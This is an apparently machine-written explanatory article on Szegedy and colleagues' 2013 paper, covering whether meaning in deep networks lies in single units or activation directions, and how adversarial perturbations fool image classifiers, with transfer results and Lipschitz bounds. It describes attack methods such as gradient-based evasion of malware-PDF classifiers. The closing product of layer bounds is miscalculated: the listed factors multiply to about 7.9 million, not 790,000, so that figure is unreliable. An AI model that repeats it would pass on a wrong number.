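# Adversarial perturbations and whether meaning in deep networks lies in single units or in feature space

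## How an image classifier represents what it sees

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported two findings about deep neural networks, the layered models that had recently become the best at image and speech recognition. The first was that a randomly weighted mixture of a network's units looked as meaningful to people as any single unit. This suggested that meaning lies in the whole space of a layer's outputs, which form a list of numbers, rather than in individual units. The second was that a change to an image that a person would hardly notice could make a network misclassify it.

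### From pixels to a class label

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and outputs a score for every class on a fixed list. The image, x, is a long list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour. The standard example from this period is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up.

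AlexNet has eight layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and, except in the last layer, replaces negative results with zero. This operation, max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The first five layers are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the layer's input and produces one number at each position. The numbers from one filter form a map, or channel. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, and its fifth has 256 filters. Some layers also apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last three layers are fully connected, so every output depends on every input.

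A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a layer's output. In a convolutional layer, however, "unit" here means a whole channel, because all positions in a channel share the same weights. For example, AlexNet's fifth layer outputs 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers after pooling, but each channel's 36 positions share weights, so *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) counts 256 functionally distinct units. To get one number per channel for each image, researchers often take the channel's largest value.

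A unit's activation is its value for a given image x. The activations of all n units in a layer form a vector, φ(x), a point in an n-dimensional activation space. AlexNet's last layer before the class scores has 4,096 units.

The final layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest percentage is the network's confidence. If the top logit rises from 4 to 8 while the others stay the same, confidence goes from 84% to 99.7%, so a moderate lead over the other classes is enough for near-certainty. The percentages for the listed classes always add up to 100%, even when the input belongs to none of them.

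Training uses backpropagation to compute how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The same algorithm can hold the weights fixed and compute how fast a chosen output (a logit, the error, one unit's activation) changes with each pixel value. These rates form the gradient with respect to the input. A small change r to the image changes the output by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the matching entry of r. For example, if two pixels have gradient entries 0.5 and −2, brightening the first by 0.1 and darkening the second by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute this gradient and use it to choose which pixels to brighten or darken.

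### Directions, readouts and rotation

A direction in activation space is a list of weights, v, with one weight per unit. Reading a layer along v means multiplying each activation in φ(x) by its weight and adding up the products, which gives the inner product ⟨φ(x), v⟩. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. That direction is usually written eᵢ, and the full set of these directions is the natural basis.

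An example with two units shows what this does. Suppose three images produce the activations in the first two columns below, and take the directions v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (−0.8, 0.6).

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout along v | Readout along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | −3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | −0.6 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

For image B the readout along v is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. This is the highest readout along v, although image B is the top image for neither unit. To interpret unit 1 alone, one would look at image A, which excites it most. Directions in a real layer can mix far more units. In a layer of 4,096 units, a random direction of length 1 spreads its weight over nearly all of them, with individual weights typically about 1/64 in size.

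The directions v and w are at right angles and both have length 1, so they can serve as a new pair of axes. Going from the unit columns to the v and w columns rotates the basis but keeps the distances between the three points the same. A and B, for example, are √10 apart in either set of coordinates. A later layer can also compute the same outputs if its weights are rotated too. Weights of (2, −1) on the two units give 8, 3 and −4 for the three images, and so do weights of (0.4, −2.2) on the rotated coordinates. Distances and weighted sums alone therefore give no reason to think that one set of axes carries meaning more than another. Szegedy and colleagues made this point about word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models of the time learned for each word. These vectors are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything, although directions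 among them capture relations such as analogies.

An image classifier is not quite as symmetrical, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. ReLU would leave the unit columns unchanged, since they have no negative entries, but it would set −3.2 and −0.6 in the rotated columns to zero and lose information. It is an empirical question whether this asymmetry is enough to align meanings with units.

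### The size of a change

Calling a change r to an image small requires a measure of its length, called a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. The maximum norm, also written L∞, is the largest change to any one pixel value.

The L2 norm and the maximum norm can rank two changes in opposite order. Suppose a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both, so it is the smaller change by the L2 norm but the larger by the maximum norm. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 norm and reported a version of it averaged over pixels, which is 0.1 for the shift and about 0.036 for the single pixel.

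Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance, though hardly anyone would see the difference. The norms are useful mainly because keeping either one small enough guarantees that the picture still looks the same.

### One unit for one thing, or a pattern over many

The question of whether single units carry meaning predates deep learning. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, in which each entity has its own computing element, from distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many entities. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) described concepts in those terms in the same year. The difference matters to anyone who inspects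 a network because, under definitions collected in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, which draws on evidence from the brain, a local unit has a meaning by itself, while a distributed unit has none unless the activity of the other units is known.

Hinton and colleagues granted that local codes are easier to understand, but argued that distributed codes are more efficient. Their example was coarse coding. Suppose units have to record the position of a dot in a plane, and each unit switches on when the dot falls inside its own circular zone. If the zones are tiny and do not overlap, one unit is on at a time, which is a local code. If the zones are large and overlap, many units are on at once, and the pattern changes whenever the dot crosses any zone's edge. Each unit then locates the dot less precisely, but the combination locates it more precisely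 because there are more edges to cross. In a space of k dimensions, the accuracy of the coarse code grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r the radius of the zones, while that of the local code grows only with the kth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the coarse code 32 times as accurate. Doubling accuracy by adding units takes twice as many units in the coarse code and 64 times as many in the local one.

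Hinton and colleagues described the limits of coarse coding. It works only when the things to represent are sparse, because if many dots are close together, each zone contains several and the pattern no longer distinguishes them. Similar patterns also have similar effects on whatever reads them. This is useful when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, because the learning automatically carries over to gorillas, but it causes interference when the items are unrelated. Orthogonal patterns would prevent the interference, but they would also prevent the generalisation.

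"Distributed" covers several kinds of code, which Olah (2023) separated in *Distributed Representations* using coloured shapes, an example from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes, a purely local code needs 16 units, one per combination. A code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs eight, and describes a green square by switching on two of them, which Olah calls composition. A dense code needs only four, since four on-off units have 16 states, but then no single unit stands for green or for square. Olah sets aside a rotated local code as a trivial case, because every unit looks like a mixture but there is a one-to-one code along other axes.

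Interpreting directions also requires caution, because finding a direction that detects a property does not establish that the network represents that property as a single feature. In Olah's 16-unit local code, a readout with a weight of 1 on each of the four units for red things and 0 on the rest detects red perfectly. Olah doubts that such a network has a "red" feature at all, because it has only separate units for red squares, red circles and so on.

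In neuroscience, the extreme case of local coding is called a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traced the term to a comic story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969, in which a surgeon removes all of a patient's "mother" cells and then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967. In the early 1970s, Gross's own laboratory reported neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces. But even the most selective face cells usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, and Gross took this as a sign that specialised cells code for a face as a group.

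### How researchers read units by 2013

Work on artificial networks still tended to focus on single units. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described two ways to find out what a unit does. One is to run a set of images through the network and keep those that excite the unit most. They noted that it is hard to decide how many images to keep, what the images have in common, and which part of each one excites the unit. The other method, activation maximisation, builds an image. It starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input, moves the image a step in that direction, rescales it to a fixed norm, and repeats until the activation stops growing. On handwritten digits and small patches of natural scenes, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same image, and an image made for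 one unit generally activated the others only weakly. They concluded that, perhaps counter-intuitively, interpretation is possible "at the unit level". Both methods work just as well on ⟨φ(x), v⟩ for any direction v, and the 2013 paper on intriguing properties added a comparison between single units and other directions.

The best-known single unit of the period came from Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. Citing "grandmother neurons" as their inspiration, they trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, then tested how well each neuron could tell faces from other objects. The best one was right 81.7% of the time. That is high for a network trained without labels, but answering "not a face" every time scores 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scores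 74%. When Le and colleagues removed the images with detectable faces from the training set, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The original network had therefore learned something from faces, but its best neuron still misclassified nearly one image in five, too many for a grandmother neuron.

For networks trained with labels, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the image patches that produced the nine strongest activations for a sample of channels in each layer. Beside each patch they put a projection of the activation back into pixels, to show which part of the patch the channel was responding to. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. The top patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed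 to have little in common until the projections picked out the grass in the background. Girshick and colleagues ranked about 10 million image regions by how strongly they activated a chosen unit. Some units responded to people or text, and another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

The images that activate a unit most strongly don't show how it responds to other images. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, point out that even if a unit's top ten images are all cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. A true cat detector fires on all cats and on nothing else, so testing for one requires the whole range of images. They tested the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer and found units close to that standard for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. They also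 counted how many channels a simple classifier needs to reach 90% of the performance it gets from all 256. It needed 15 for people, 100 for sofas and cows, and between 30 and 50 for twelve of the twenty classes. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identifies another major limitation of visualisation, which is that the interpretation usually rests on visual inspection by the people who developed the method.

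Researchers discussed small changes to the input much less, since hardly anyone expected them to cause trouble. Szegedy and colleagues described, and then rejected, the assumption that every altered version of a training image within some small radius still gets a high probability for the correct class. The existing evidence seemed to support this assumption. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and found the output stable under shifts and changes of scale, though not in general under rotation. Le and colleagues found their face neuron robust to shifts, scaling and turns of the head. But both groups had chosen these changes in advance because they occur in ordinary photographs. A small change to an image can go in any direction in pixel space, and neither group searched for the worst one.

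## The 2013 claim that random directions mean as much as single units

Earlier work had interpreted a unit by finding the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this assumes a layer's units form a basis that is particularly useful for extracting meaning. To test this, they applied the same method to random directions and checked whether the resulting images had less in common.

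### Top images for units and for random directions

For unit i, the method looks for the image

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, with x taken from a set I,

where "arg max" means the x that gives the largest value and I is a set of images that the network did not see in training. In practice researchers keep several images close to the maximum. For a random direction v, the formula is the same with v in place of eᵢ.

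Szegedy and colleagues did this with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the MNIST test images as I. They repeated it with AlexNet and the ImageNet validation images. For each network, they printed four rows of top images for single units and four for random directions, with captions describing what the images in each row seem to share.

| Network | Four single units | Four random directions |
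|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lower round stroke; upper round stroke or lower straight stroke; round stroke at upper left; diagonal straight stroke | Upper straight stroke or lower round stroke; loop at lower left; round stroke at the top; round stroke at upper right |
| AlexNet | White flowers; postures; round, spiky flowers; round green or yellow objects | White, spread flowers; white dogs; spread shapes; dogs with brown heads |

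Without the column headings, it would be hard to tell which captions belong to units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting φ(x). This cast doubt on the idea that networks "disentangle" the factors that vary between images, for example by representing colour in one unit and shape in another. More broadly, they suggested that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the semantic information in a network's high layers.

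The evidence for this is thin. It consists of 16 rows of images, which Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye, knowing which rows came from units. They used no independent raters or score, and did not report how many directions they looked at or how they picked the rows. In one caption for the altered images in the second half of the paper, they describe the examples as "strictly randomly chosen", but they do not say this in the captions for these rows. Some of the descriptions are also loose. Two of the digit captions join different strokes with "or", and "postures" or "spread shapes" could fit many photographs. The type of MNIST network is also unclear, since they call it convolutional but list only fully connected and autoencoder-based networks for MNIST.

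In November 2014, the statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a related problem in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, his slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. People are very good at finding links between random objects. Shalizi cited a 2009 experiment in which people looked at random lists of words and came up with themes such as "related to motel service". The 2013 comparison therefore lacked a control, a row of randomly chosen images to test how much meaning people would find in them. Ryan Tibshirani, who was in the audience, suggested that the top images for units might be more "prototypical" than those for random directions. The 2013 comparison could not have detected such a difference, because it didn't measure how well a row fits its description.

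### What the comparison can support

Szegedy and colleagues' wording allows three different claims, and the experiment bears on each of them differently.

The experiment does not support the most radical claim, that single units carry no meaning, although the phrase about the space "rather than" the units suggests it. The rows of images for single units were readable, and an observer learns at least something about a unit from seeing that its top images are all white flowers.

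A more moderate claim is that units carry no more meaning than random directions, which is what "no distinction" in the paper's abstract amounts to. Testing this requires measuring how often each gives readable rows. Eight random rows would have been enough to show a large difference if they had been jumbles, but they could not rule out a moderate one. If nearly all units gave readable rows but only 80% of random directions did, all eight random rows would still be readable about 17% of the time, and more often if someone picked the clearest ones. *Feature Visualization* (2017) later reported that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units, in line with the quantitative retest in *Network Dissection* (2017).

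The weakest claim is that meaning can also be found in combinations of units. The experiment supports this if "meaning" refers to a visible property that the top images share. The claim could be true whether or not single units are special.

Szegedy and colleagues themselves noted that top images do not explain a layer's behaviour on other inputs.

### Why almost any direction gives similar top images

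We can expect random directions to give readable rows whatever the units mean. To see why, suppose that a layer has two units, and that images of the digit 2 cluster around the point (3, 1) in activation space and images of the digit 5 around (1, 3). These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Readout | Images of 2 | Images of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, direction (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 2, direction (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
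| Direction (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The top images for unit 1 are all 2s. So are those for the direction (0.8, −0.6), because the centre of the 2s gives a readout of 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 and the centre of the other digit gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0. An observer would label both the unit and the direction "detects 2s". Only directions close to (0.71, 0.71) or its opposite mix the two digits. If each image lies within 0.3 of its digit's centre, the two digits' readouts don't overlap for about 86% of directions.

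Much the same is true of a layer with many units. Along a random direction in n dimensions, the gap between two cluster centres typically shrinks by a factor of √n, but so does the spread within each cluster. Clusters that are far apart compared with their spread therefore tend to stay apart in the readout. The top images come from whichever cluster lies furthest along the direction, and they look alike because they were already close together in activation space.

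Random directions would give readable rows of top images even in a network whose units held all the meaning. Imagine ten units, each of which has an activation of 1 for its own digit and 0 for the other nine. The readout of a digit along a random direction v is the weight that v puts on that digit's unit. If the largest weight is on the unit for 7, the top images are all 7s. Every random direction therefore gives a row of a single digit, even though the code is purely local. The unit for 7 and this random direction differ only further down the ranking, where the unit gives 0 for every other digit and the random direction gives each digit its own value. Rows of top images leave out these lower-ranked images, so similar rows for units and random directions cannot show that units carry no more meaning than random directions.

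Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the comparison on text with the controls that were missing in 2013. They fed 624,712 sentences from four collections to BERT, a language model from 2018, and studied its final layer, which has 768 units. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the top sentences for some direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 units, 82% of those for 33 random directions and 14% of 29 random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, one of the two found a pattern, so Shalizi's worry was justified. But chance does not explain the result, because top sentences do have more in common than random ones.

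In BERT's final layer, units did no better than random directions. The samples are small, though, and the counts are compatible with a true gap of nearly 20 percentage points in favour of units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. The result also does not transfer directly to AlexNet, because BERT's final layer has no ReLU or similar function that acts on each unit's output separately.

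Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to clustering. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences for a direction often come from one neighbourhood. The researchers compared the distances among top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for directions without one (a mean score of 0.026 against 0.010).

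The clusters also depend on the data the researcher uses. The top sentences for unit 221 were about the meaning of songs when they came from questions on the website Quora, but started with dates when they came from Wikipedia passages. Units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The same is true of the two-digit illustration, where the top images for unit 1 would be 5s if the set I contained no 2s. Szegedy and colleagues could not have noticed this because they used only one set of images for each network.

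For image networks, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced judgement by eye with a score, the average similarity of a direction's top five images. A second network computes the similarity. The score agreed only moderately well with human judgements, and only for early layers. In an early layer of a network trained on small photographs, directions that pointed to the centres of activation clusters scored higher than single units. Most sums of two units scored lower than the better unit of the pair, although a good fraction scored higher. These results support the weak claim that meaning is also found in combinations of units, but for chosen directions, not random ones. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks, so some of what makes top images look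 meaningful must come from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

The problem persists with newer methods. A sparse autoencoder is trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one version reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a random projection determined each feature's activation pattern, yet about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7 on an automated interpretability test.

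### The comparison with word vectors

Szegedy and colleagues supported their conclusion with a similar and, in their view, even stronger result about language. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple models to predict words from their neighbours, or the neighbours from a word. Differences between the resulting word vectors capture relations. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", one computes

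vector(biggest) − vector(big) + vector(small)

and looks for the nearest word, which is "smallest" if the vectors are well trained. The same arithmetic with "king", "man" and "woman" leads to "queen". The difference vector(biggest) − vector(big) thus acts as a direction for the superlative.

Mikolov and colleagues tested this on 8,869 questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and 10,675 about grammar. An answer counted as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one, so synonyms were errors. One of their models, which used 640 numbers per word, got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions right. This is much firmer evidence than rows of images judged by eye, but it shows only that some directions in the space carry meaning. Mikolov and colleagues built their directions from pairs of words with a known relation, so their result isn't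 evidence about directions picked at random.

The rotation argument against individual coordinates also applies to these analogies. For any rotation R, R(a) − R(b) + R(c) = R(a − b + c), so rotating every word vector leaves the nearest word unchanged for every analogy question. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) extends the argument to any invertible matrix, as long as the weights that follow undo the transformation.

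Some directions in a word space are still more meaningful than others. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible, to word vectors of 300 numbers. This produced meaningful axes that were not the original coordinates. The top words on one axis included "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and those on another included "cars" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also had a large value on an axis for Italian things.

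The rotation argument does not apply to AlexNet because AlexNet uses ReLU. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested how much rotation matters in a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated the first layer's weighted sums before the ReLU, froze that layer and retrained all later ones, then did the same to the next layer, and so on. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the network's error rose about as much as when they left the same layers untrained.

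The choice of axes therefore matters in an image network, but this does not mean that people can name each unit. There is also no single correct set of units, since Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights learned different ones. Still, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the unit axes of separately trained networks line up better than chance, which would not happen if each network's axes were an arbitrary rotation.

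## Imperceptible changes that flip predictions, first reported in 2013

For their second finding, Szegedy and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label they had chosen. They called the changed image an adversarial example. The change itself is called an adversarial perturbation.

### Finding the smallest change

Let x be an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) the label that the network gives it, and l a different label. The search is for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that meets two conditions:

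1. f(x + r) = l
2. x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The first condition requires the network to give the changed image the chosen label. The second keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so x + r is still a valid image.

Gradient methods cannot handle the first condition directly, because a label either changes or stays the same and there is no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss, the measure of error from training, which falls smoothly as the probability of l rises. The problem is then to minimise

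c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where c is a positive number that sets the price of a larger change. If c is very high, the cheapest choice is to leave the image almost as it is, and the label does not flip. If c is close to zero, the label flips but r is larger than it needs to be. The best value is therefore the highest c at which the label still flips. (Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss.)

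For each value of c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS. This standard algorithm computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, uses the last few gradients to estimate how the function curves, and takes a step that keeps every pixel within its allowed range.

They described the search over c only as a "line search". Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, gave the steps for their own version, which puts the weight on the loss instead and looks for the lowest weight that works. They start with a tiny weight and double it until the label flips. Then they repeatedly halve the interval between a weight that fails and one that works. For example, if 8 is the first weight that works, they try 4, which fails, and then 6. The computation is small for deep learning, with 784 unknowns for an MNIST digit and 146,523 for the photographs they used.

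Because a network's loss has many local minima, this procedure finds a small perturbation but not necessarily the smallest. The size of the perturbation it finds is therefore an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction.

### Earlier attacks on classifiers

Researchers in computer security had been attacking classifiers since 2004. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the first systematic studies dealt with linear classifiers and used spam filters as their running example. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to attack non-linear classifiers as well, including small neural networks.

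In one demonstration, they altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier took it for a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. They limited the total change in brightness to the equivalent of turning about 20 black pixels white. In another, they disguised malicious PDF files from classifiers that counted keywords in the file's structure. They only added keywords, because removing them could break the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, but this was because their output was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, which left the gradient close to zero. Adding a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known harmless ones largely solved this problem.

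Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see the classifier's weights. They trained a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by the target classifier, then used it to compute the attack. Without the additional term, this worked only slightly less often than attacking the target directly.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Biggio co-wrote, credits Biggio's group and Szegedy's group with independent discoveries. Szegedy's group added the findings that deep networks for photographs fail under changes that people can hardly see, and that such a change exists for practically every image.

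### Results on photographs and digits

For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues took correctly classified photographs of various things and chose "ostrich" as the new label. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures they printed as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065. Distortion here is the pixel-averaged version of the L2 norm,

√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n),

where x′ is the altered image and n the number of pixel values. With 256 brightness levels, 0.0065 is less than two levels. To show the differences in print, they magnified them tenfold.

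Szegedy and colleagues also attacked the network that Le and colleagues had trained on YouTube frames without labels. They trained a car detector on the network's last layer, then altered pictures of cars so that the detector no longer recognised them. They reported finding a close adversarial example for every image in every network they studied.

On MNIST, they measured how much distortion it took to reduce each model's accuracy on the training images to 0%. Three of the models are linear classifiers, which compute class scores directly from the pixels. They differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

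| Model | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

High accuracy on ordinary digits did not make a network resistant to perturbations. The network with two layers of 100 units makes less than a quarter as many test errors as the best linear model, but slightly less distortion is enough to fool it. The word "imperceptible" describes the changes to photographs better than the changes to digits, since a distortion of 0.06 is about 15 brightness levels. Tabacof and Valle likewise found that the distortions were larger and more visible on digits.

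Random changes of the same size as an adversarial perturbation cause few errors, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits became hardly readable, yet 51% still got the right label. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, caused only 5% errors in the network with 100-unit layers and 4.3% in the one with 200-unit layers.

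### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a perturbation fitted precisely to one network also affects others by giving each model the digits they had altered to fool the other models. The table shows the errors of the three models that made almost no errors on the unaltered training images (0%, 0% and 0.57%).

| Digits altered to fool | Distortion | Errors, 100-unit layers | Errors, 200-unit layers | Errors, autoencoder |
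|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.10 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, very strong decay | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit layers | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit layers | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The fairest comparison is at a distortion of 0.10, where random noise caused no errors in the network with 100-unit layers, but perturbations made for the linear model caused an error rate of 35.9%. Much of the variation between rows reflects the size of the perturbations. Small perturbations were enough to fool the weak-decay linear model, and these hardly affected other models.

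The linear models' error rates on digits altered to fool other models are harder to interpret. The linear model with very strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool the network with 100-unit layers, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

Because all these models had been trained on the same 60,000 images, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same architecture, and B had larger layers. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits. Szegedy and colleagues then altered the test digits to fool each network, first with the smallest perturbation that worked and then with that perturbation enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

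| Test digits altered to fool | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, smallest distortion (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B, smallest distortion (0.059) | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C, smallest distortion (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise of 0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, extended to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, extended to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, extended to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
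| None (random noise of 0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion, perturbations made for A transfer weakly to C, giving it an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise. This is expected because the smallest perturbation moves a digit just across A's boundary between two labels, and C's boundary may lie slightly further away. Extending the perturbation raises C's error rate to 43%, while noise of the same size leaves it at 2.7%. The two networks share directions in which they are vulnerable, even though their boundaries differ. The training images seem to matter more than the architecture. Extended perturbations for A fool B, which has the same training images but different layers, 98% of the time, compared with 43% for C.

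These figures show that adversarial examples don't merely exploit quirks a network learned from its own training images. C was trained on none of A's images, so perturbations based on such quirks should have affected it no more than noise does. The figures also rule out accidents of a single training run. The linear model with weak decay provides further evidence. It hardly overfits, with a training error of 6.7% and a test error of 7.4%, yet a distortion of 0.062 is enough to make it misclassify images.

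Overfitting in a broader sense remains possible. Both halves of MNIST come from the same collection, so networks trained on them could rely on the same fragile patterns, which researchers have proposed since 2019 as an explanation for transfer. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) varied the penalty on large weights in linear classifiers and found the strongest adversarial examples when the penalty was low, which they took as a symptom of overfitting. The three linear models from 2013 fit this pattern, although stronger weight decay also made them less accurate. The 2013 evidence for transfer is narrow because it comes entirely from small, non-convolutional models trained on handwritten digits.

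Szegedy and colleagues inferred that adversarial examples might be useful in training. They mixed such examples into the training data, an early form of adversarial training, and cut a small network's error on ordinary test digits from 1.6% to under 1.2%.

### How much a network can amplify a change

To explain how a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the output, Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit on how much each layer can amplify a change. A function φ has the Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

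‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L·‖r‖

for all x and r. With L = 3, a change to the input can grow to at most three times its length.

A layer with ReLU computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights and b a list of constants. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The constants cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so

‖max(0, W(x + r) + b) − max(0, Wx + b)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖r‖.

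Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ‖W‖. For a convolutional layer, the Fourier transform makes ‖W‖ manageable to compute, because a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately and ‖W‖ is the largest stretch over all frequencies. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the bounds multiply, and a network with K layers has a Lipschitz constant L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

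Szegedy and colleagues published limits for AlexNet's eight layers but did not multiply them:

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000.

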